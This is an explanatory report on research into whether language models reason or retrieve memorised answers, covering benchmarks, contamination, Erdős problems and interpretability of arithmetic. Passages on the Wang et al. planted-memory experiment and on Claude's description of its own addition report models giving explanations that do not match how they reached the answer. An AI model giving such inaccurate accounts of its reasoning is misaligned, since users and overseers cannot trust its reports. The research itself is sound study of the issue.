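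These results concern fine-tuning examples and a simpler method that leaves out the Hessian. Kim and colleagues distinguish their subject from how pretraining documents influence a model's answers. But the slope questions share a format as well as a procedure, and the control questions only partly separate the two. A stricter test would be to ask for the same slope in several formats and check whether the same documents remained influential.

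Some evidence suggests that high influence scores can guide training. When Ruis and colleagues removed influential examples from fine-tuning data and retrained a model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, also studied fine-tuning, and found that maths and code examples each helped with the other subject. Hard maths problems had the most influence on maths and also helped with code, while easy programming tasks helped most with code.

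Replacing easy maths problems in the training data with hard ones, and hard programming tasks with easy ones, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for school students, from 10% to 20%. The model's score on a programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The AIME gain amounts to only three of the competition's 30 problems, but the experiment supports the idea that training on one kind of reasoning can benefit another, at least during post-training.

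None of this shows which documents first cause a procedure to form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) investigates this by tracing identifiable parts of a model, rather than its answers, to training data. Its experiments also change the data to test whether particular examples affect circuit formation.

### Common numbers and common phrases

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-style models on tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. They compared the models' accuracy on each question with how often its numbers and other terms appeared in the training text. They could count the terms because the models had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The models were consistently more accurate on questions with common terms. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most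 common 10% of terms than for the least common 10%.

Somebody who knows how to multiply 24 by 18 can also multiply 23 by 18, however rarely they have seen 23. The gap therefore suggests that these models had memorised answers to common questions or had procedures that worked only for familiar numbers, but a correlation can't show which. Common numbers may also be smaller or rounder, which would make them easier to calculate with. These are older models, and the gap may be smaller in current ones.

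Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for the same dependence inside written-out reasoning. They used OLMo 2 13B, which has a searchable training corpus. For each token in a reasoning step, they took the 20 candidates that the model considered most likely and counted how often each followed the same preceding words in the corpus. They then compared the two rankings:

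local score = ρ(model's probability of each candidate, count of the preceding words followed by that candidate)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly. A long-range score is based on how often a candidate appears together with important words from the question, and a mid-range score does the same with words from the answer so far. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, occurred in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The wrong number had a local score of 0.81 but a long-range score of 0.03. The researchers conclude that the common phrase "appearing 5" had more effect than the list.

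They also made the questions less typical, for example by using larger numbers, decimals or binary. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6% on school maths problems, and from 89.8% to 39.3% on the bare calculations from those problems. But larger numbers and binary arithmetic are harder as well as rarer, so rarity can't account for the whole drop.

Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary questions, but lower scores on the unusual questions. Following common patterns therefore seems to help when they suit the problem and to cause errors when they don't. Recall can also work better than step-by-step reasoning. When capitalising book titles, the model got 87.5% right if it answered directly, but only 26.7% if it wrote out the steps.

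Li and colleagues report that local patterns were the main source of up to 67% of wrong tokens. Their method assigns each wrong token to whichever of the three scores is highest, even when all three are low, so memorisation did not necessarily cause 67% of the errors. A better test is whether high scores identify errors. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random choice. For school maths problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%.

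A high score doesn't by itself show memorisation, because any good predictor, including one that has learned a general rule, tends to give higher probability to words that often follow the preceding ones. But Li and colleagues show that this tendency can compete with the right calculation at individual tokens.

These findings are compatible with those of Ruis and colleagues. A model may have learned how to calculate a slope from many explanations and still write a wrong digit because that digit often follows the preceding words in its training data. Ruis and colleagues claim that models can reason by combining what they have learned from documents that demonstrate a procedure. They don't claim that reasoning is independent of the statistics of the training data, or that models never retrieve answers.

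## Do the abilities survive when the problem is changed or new?

Strong language models keep most of their ability on newly written school maths problems, while weaker ones lose some of it. But irrelevant details misled even the strongest models tested in 2024. In 2026, one model proved mathematical conjectures with no published proof, so it can't have recalled the answers. A model could still pass such tests by recombining memorised methods.

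### One problem in five versions

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Because the problem is public, a model's training data may include it and its answer. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes it hard to tell whether a model that answers correctly has worked out the answer or memorised it.

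Changing a problem can help show whether a model has learned a procedure or only stored an answer. For each of these invented variations, the last column shows what a model would answer if it had stored only the answer to the original problem.

| Version | Correct answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 624 | 624 |
| Maria writes the letters | 624 | 624 |
| Each letter has five pages | 1,040 | 624 |
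| One of the friends lives abroad | 624 | 624 |
| A year has 50 weeks | 600 | 624 |

A memorised answer stays correct when a problem's names change or it gains an irrelevant fact, and fails only when the numbers or rules change. Changing a name can still reveal word-for-word memory, which often depends on the exact wording, and adding an irrelevant fact tests whether the model can identify which facts matter.

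Altered problems may be harder than the originals, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model relied on memory. If the score doesn't change, the model may still lack a fully general procedure. For example, a model that has trained on hundreds of problems about letters may have learned a routine that works only for those.

### Newly written problems

The most direct check is to write new problems of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write them without using any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and called this set GSM1k.

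A lower score on the new problems would prove little if they were harder, so the researchers compared the two sets. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and rewarded them for picking out the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

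Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, did worse, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters. Familiarity with the test therefore inflated some scores, but it can't explain most of the correct answers.

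Contamination seems to explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test questions, assuming that training on a question raises this probability. Models that gave the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The developers of one family of maths models had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet those models showed almost no drop. Developers can also tailor a model to a test without training on it, for example by releasing whichever saved version scores highest.

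The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This evidence is indirect, but it shows why contamination and general ability can coexist, since a model gains little from having stored an answer it can already work out.

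### Old problems with new numbers

Another approach is to keep the structure of a problem and replace its details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant detail. These are some of the scores, in percent:

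| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The last of these was an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is not a guide to current models.

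Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most models scored lower when the names and numbers in problems changed, and that new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Scores also varied between sets of 100 problems with the same structure. The researchers took these results as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

But random slips could produce similar variation. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. For Gemma 2 9B, which averaged 79.1%, the reported spread was about 3 points. The scores of a person who knows the method but sometimes makes mistakes would also vary from set to set.

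The size of the drop is also uncertain, because each model's original score is based on only 100 problems. Critics have proposed a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than their average on the new versions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if these happened to be slightly easier, most models would drop together.

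Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The researchers found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. When they allowed for this difference, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

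For five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer statistically significant under any of the four alternative prompts. Two of these prompts asked for a short computer program, so that a computer did the arithmetic, and the other two only changed how the worked examples were written. If the models had simply stored the original answers, it would be surprising for these changes to remove the effect. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop, particularly with so few original problems. Długosz and colleagues conclude that different models fail for different reasons, including weak arithmetic and trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object.

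Adding conditions to a problem tests whether a model can extend a procedure. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Lowering the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes reduces the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces it to $18. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra condition and to 41.8% with two, whereas o1-preview's hardly changed. The small models' difficulty with longer problems was therefore not a limit on language models in general.

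### Details that don't matter

Adding irrelevant facts to problems caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, both subtracted five and answered 185. Most models did little better when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant fact.

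Recalling a stored answer can't explain this mistake, because the models did the calculation and added an unnecessary step. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did call for subtraction. People who write school problems seldom include a number that has no purpose, and a model trained to predict those problems would learn this habit. If this explanation is right, the model has a working procedure for the sum but relies on the conventions of school problems to decide which numbers to include.

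People share these expectations, and some of the altered problems are ambiguous. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini compared only what the customer would keep and answered $39. A person might reasonably assume that the donation affects the answer too. The researchers reviewed ten samples from each template by hand, along with any problem that fewer than two models solved, but such checks can't catch every ambiguity.

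Mirzadeh and colleagues write that one would not expect a pupil who understood the maths to vary so much when only names change. They assume this about pupils, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested people on both of their sets. Without a similar comparison for irrelevant facts, it is hard to say how much of the drop is specific to language models. Still, o1-preview's score fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, which is a large drop for a model that had little trouble with the longer problems.

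### Changing the rules

A stricter test changes a rule that holds in nearly all the training text. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add in bases other than ten, among other tasks. In base 9, a carry is worth nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 38, one first adds 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six left over. One writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 86. A model that relies on a stored 47 + 38 = 85 gets this wrong, while a sufficiently general procedure for carrying works once ten is replaced by nine.

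GPT-4 and the other models did much worse under the unfamiliar rules than under the usual ones, but often still did better than chance. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that a model had understood the new rule. The results suggest that the models had learned something that carries over to other bases, but that much of their skill was specific to the familiar case. People who learned to add in base 10 would also be slower and less accurate in base 9 without practice. Practice makes some procedures quicker without making them more general, so a drop in accuracy does not show that the general procedure is missing.

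Logic puzzles can be used to measure memorisation and reasoning together. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that he and Ann are the same kind. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight, but then his statement would also be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says that they are different kinds, Ann is the knave and Bob is the knight, so a model that repeats the first solution gets both wrong.

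Chulin Xie, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained models further on puzzles of this kind. They then made small changes to the puzzles and calculated

memorisation score = share of puzzles solved × (1 − share of those still solved after a small change)

If a model solves 90% of its training puzzles, for instance, and fails a third of those after they are changed, its score is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. A model gets a low score if it solves few puzzles, or if it solves many and can still solve most of them after the change.

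After this training, models could solve nearly all the puzzles they had trained on but often failed on slightly altered versions, so they had memorised a good deal. But the same training made them better at new puzzles. The researchers concluded that reasoning skill had developed alongside memorisation. A model that does poorly on an altered puzzle may therefore have learned a useful procedure but sometimes use a stored solution instead. In the grokking experiments on arithmetic, by contrast, a general procedure eventually replaced the memorised answers.

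### An answer from the written steps or from memory

Current reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. These steps might produce the answer, or the model might recall the answer and write steps that lead to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, interfered with the steps and the recall separately, using multiple-choice questions that a model could already answer correctly.

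To interfere with the steps, they added a false hint to the model's own reasoning, such as a remark that a reliable expert prefers option B. To interfere with memory, they trained the model to associate the question with a wrong answer. They then counted how often the model switched to the suggested or planted answer. Both methods changed some answers in every model and subject tested. The effect was stronger when the hint and the planted memory pointed to the same wrong answer than when either was used alone.

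When the hinted and planted answers were different and both wrong, R1-Llama-8B, a model trained on reasoning written by a larger one, gave the hinted answer in 37.8% of cases and the planted one in 38.1%. Memory had less influence on maths and logic than on other subjects, and larger models were better at resisting both kinds of interference. Models sometimes wrote an argument for the planted answer before giving it, so a plausible argument doesn't prove that the model reached its answer by following it.

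The researchers also looked for parts of R1-Llama-8B that determine which of the two sources its answers come from. They trained probes on its attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers, to predict whether planting a memory had worked. Replacing the activations of the 5% most predictive heads with those from the original model restored the correct answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 2.1%. These interventions show that the selected heads help determine which answer the model gives.

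This experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary answer comes from memory, because the researchers planted the false memories, and repeated training on a single answer may create a stronger memory than pretraining usually does. Following the hint may also reflect deference to an expert more than reliance on the written steps.

Wang and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning resisted planted memories better than models trained on another model's reasoning, but many of those models also differed in other ways. A more controlled comparison started from R1-Llama-8B. Reinforcement learning on maths and logic questions lowered its rate of planted answers from 38.1% to 26.2% and its rate of hinted answers from 37.8% to 25.9%. When Wang and colleagues also trained it to forget memorised answers along the way, both rates fell a little further, and accuracy on maths and logic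 rose from 86.9% to 89.1%. (A later section discusses what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning.)

### Problems with no published answer

A model can't recall a solution that doesn't exist, so unsolved problems avoid much of the trouble with contamination. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, introduces a test of 68 that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from 652 open problems. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

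Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

One of the two solved problems is about adding every pair in a set of *n* different whole numbers and counting the primes that divide at least one of the sums. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sums are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed minimum number of primes from about 14 to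 1,000.

GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems at least once in further attempts with larger budgets and other settings. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. One of the five was a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called his first serious problem, to which the model found a counterexample. It failed in another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems.

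These results rule out recall of a complete known solution about as well as any test can. Among the models Epoch AI has tested, the latest published training cutoff is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68. The repeated solutions also count against recall. Of four successful proofs of the problem about primes, three appeared to be distinct, and six disproofs of another conjecture included three distinct arguments. A model that had stored an unpublished proof would more likely have reproduced the same one each time. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that their comparison of the arguments is preliminary.

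But a low score doesn't show that a model can only recall its training text. The model might find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean, a task that can be very laborious if the argument uses a theorem that the Lean library lacks. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose, and its later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

### How far others can check the claims

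OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all announced mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Such announcements can be correct but still give little indication of how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's objection that companies announce their successes and leave out their failures. It is also often unclear how much people helped. When OpenAI presented results on ten open problems in August 2026, it said the computation behind the solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

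The Erdős test addresses most of these objections by fixing the problems and budget in advance, allowing no human help and counting every failure. Its proof checker also guards against cheating, for example by rejecting a proof of a slightly different statement. The remaining risk of human error is that a Lean statement may not match the intended problem. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that did not come from an existing library.

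A separate project, First Proof, used problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven problems received at least one passing grade. These problems may be easier than Bloom's, but each had a known solution, so no system could fail because a problem was impossible. Referees can misjudge a proof in ways that Lean cannot, but they can also assess its novelty, which Lean does not.

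The number of solved problems has also risen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, and many of the solutions appeared in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. As these solutions enter training data, the problems will carry the same risk of contamination as GSM8K when used to test later models. Epoch AI can then compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

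### New proofs from known methods

A new proof can still rely heavily on memory. GPT-6 Astra had learned much of published mathematics, and during the test it could also search an offline collection of 476,000 papers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on standard techniques.

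One of the five solutions shows how hard it is to separate applying a known technique from finding a new idea. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is that a network of points joined by lines must contain every possible tree of a certain size if it has enough lines. A tree is a connected network without loops. In a short proof, GPT-6 Astra considers all the orders in which the points can be listed and counts certain arrangements in two ways. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, but mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades without finding the right thing to count.

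In this report, recombination doesn't count as memorising the answer. The model may have memorised the technique, but it still has to choose it, adapt it and connect it to the other steps, and it has no stored text that shows how to do this for the new problem. A correct proof can't show whether the model does this with a few general procedures or many narrower ones.

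## Does a model run one procedure or many special cases?

Pretrained models add small numbers by combining many partial or approximate calculations, at least some of which work like small memorised tables. They reuse the same mechanisms across thousands of sums and in very different kinds of text, but do not seem to use the column method that people learn at school. Researchers know this in some detail only for simple arithmetic. For other kinds of reasoning, they have evidence that models reuse mechanisms but know much less about how those mechanisms work.

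### How researchers find and test a circuit

At each token position, a model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every attention and MLP layer reads and adds to. Each MLP layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A circuit is a set of these parts that together carry out a particular computation.

Activation patching is the usual way to find which parts of a model matter to a calculation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a model two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" (answer 158) and "21 + 17 =" (answer 38). They then ran the first prompt again, but replaced the output of one part of the model with its output from the second prompt. If 158 becomes less likely or 38 more likely, that part matters to the calculation.

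To check a circuit, they replaced the output of every part outside it with that part's average over many sums, which removes any information about the sum in question. They then calculated

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score without it) / (score of the full model − score without it)

The score is the model's logit (its raw output value) for the correct answer, divided by its highest logit. In the comparison without the circuit, every part of the model gives its average output. The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B had a faithfulness of 0.96, so it accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on these prompts.

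A probe is easier to build but gives weaker evidence. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes on a model's internal activity to detect whether it had recalled a name or read it in the prompt. The best probes scored 0.96 out of 1, but classifiers given only the words of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67. Passages about well-known things use somewhat different vocabulary, so part of the probes' success could come from detecting the topic.

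Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the model uses the information, which only a causal intervention such as activation patching can test.

### Adding numbers on several circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three models trained on general text add two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the 10,000 possible sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

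All three models represent a number as a point on several circles and on a straight line. For a number *a*, the representation is built from

*a*, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The period *T* is how far one must count to go once round the circle. A number's position on the circle with period 10 so gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. The researchers call the whole shape a helix because a point that circles while moving along a line traces a spiral.

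To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each circle separately. For 47 + 38, this gives:

| Period | Position of 47 | Position of 38 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 47 | 38 | 85 |

The last circle already gives the answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 85 into 84. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a case study by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that models also use the smaller circles because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them, but describes the question as still open.

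To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in all the activations for that number. Patching in a fit made from powers of the number, such as *a*² and *a*³, raised the logit by only 3.09.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers across its 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert this into the answer. This resembles the method Nanda and colleagues found in a small network trained only on modular addition.

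However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the standard identities for adding angles, but their evidence is only that helices for the two numbers go in and a helix for the sum comes out. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. In GPT-J, the helix explained less about multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 without a remainder and solving a simple equation, so these tasks may depend on something else.

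### Two hundred neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, again including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models add using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" reports that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a pattern that people can recognise. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division.

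A few such rules can identify an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 130 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three, so it gets the highest score. (The first rule comes from the study and the other two are invented.)

The researchers sorted the neurons into types and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that matched the type, and by less on other problems. When they instead chose neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem, switching off 25 per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than problems it got right, so its errors did not come from a lack of applicable rules. However, the neurons gave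 the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

The rules also developed gradually. The researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. They saw no sign of a sudden switch from another mechanism, like the one seen in grokking. They did not examine versions from before step 23,000, so they could have missed an earlier switch.

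The researchers could classify 91% of the most important neurons, but their criteria were fairly generous. They defined the types after looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a type by more than 60%. The result shows that the neurons respond to regular patterns, but not that the model treats each pattern as a separate rule.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret, a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The second network had 30 million of these units, called features, only a few of which are active at once.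 The researchers traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by intervening in the original model.

Researchers found that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. The rough path has features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and these activate a feature for sums near 92. The exact path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates another for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The rough path can therefore be off by a few units without causing a mistake.

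When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The features active while it answered showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. A model's account of its own method may therefore be closer to a prediction of what a person would write than to a description of what the model did.

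The feature for last digits 6 and 9 is in effect one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums, but Claude uses it in very different contexts. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, in this case 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

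This is good evidence of sharing, because we wouldn't expect a model that had only memorised the citation to use the same feature as for a bare sum. But the example was selected. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how a citation triggers addition in Claude.

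### Whether the three accounts conflict

The three accounts mostly describe similar machinery at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be both one of Nikankin and colleagues' narrow rules and a response to a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of period 10. In GPT-J, the activity of the important neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same periods as the circles. Claude's exact path also depends on last digits, and either a range rule or a position on a large circle could provide a rough estimate.

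Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with Nikankin and colleagues about whether the rules have a common basis. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages, in which some layers build one representation of the sum and later layers read the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, each adding a little support to certain answers, and they regard the circles as only part of a more complex mechanism. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. But they used different prompts and ranges of numbers, and only Nikankin and colleagues examined all four operations in detail. Settling the question would require showing how the neurons combine the two numbers, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate.

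Goodfire found some evidence that a model uses one procedure for several tasks. It identified a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds positions on circles. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same neurons do ordinary sums and count days of the week, with very similar patterns of activity. When the researchers changed the neurons' output, the month in the answer changed to match. But they had to make the circles many times larger than normal, so they call their explanation incomplete.

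None of these accounts includes a step in which the model carries a 1. So a model that adds the way Claude does has no carrying step to skip when it predicts a writer who always forgets to carry. To predict that this writer will put 47 + 38 = 75, it could lower its rough estimate by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. It could also write out the column method line by line and leave out the carry. Both would be small changes to shared machinery, but only the second would resemble what the writer does.

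### Removing what a model has memorised

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature of the loss to try to separate memorised text from general abilities throughout a model's weights, rather than tracing a single task. Influence functions also use this curvature.

A small change to the weights can make a model lose a memorised passage, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in some directions in weight space. But each passage has its own sharp directions, so they look nearly flat when the curvature is averaged over a lot of text. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction that a shared mechanism uses might have a curvature of only 2 for every passage, but its average would be 2, which is twenty times higher.

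Merullo and colleagues estimated this average from about 20 million tokens for OLMo 2 7B. They divided the weights of three late MLP layers into components, ranked these by curvature and removed the flattest. The model could exactly complete 99.9% of a set of memorised web passages before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

They then compared the model's accuracy on other tasks before and after the edit:

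| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and maths problems | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning seems to depend mostly on components the model uses for many kinds of text, while arithmetic depends more on narrow ones. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston 80 and Toulouse 160. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260, because it could no longer do the final sum reliably. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts more than common ones, and accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

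The drop in arithmetic fits the idea that models add with many narrow rules, but doesn't prove it. Merullo and colleagues say that the model may have memorised the sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions in the weights. They also say that the edit may break a delicate structure for arithmetic, of the kind Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Small errors matter more in arithmetic than in many arguments, because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

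The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of next-token prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler method that doesn't use curvature suppressed memorised text about as well in this model, leaving 3.0% of the web passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Curvature plausibly explains why memorised text can be separated from general abilities, but other ways of dividing the weights can also separate them.

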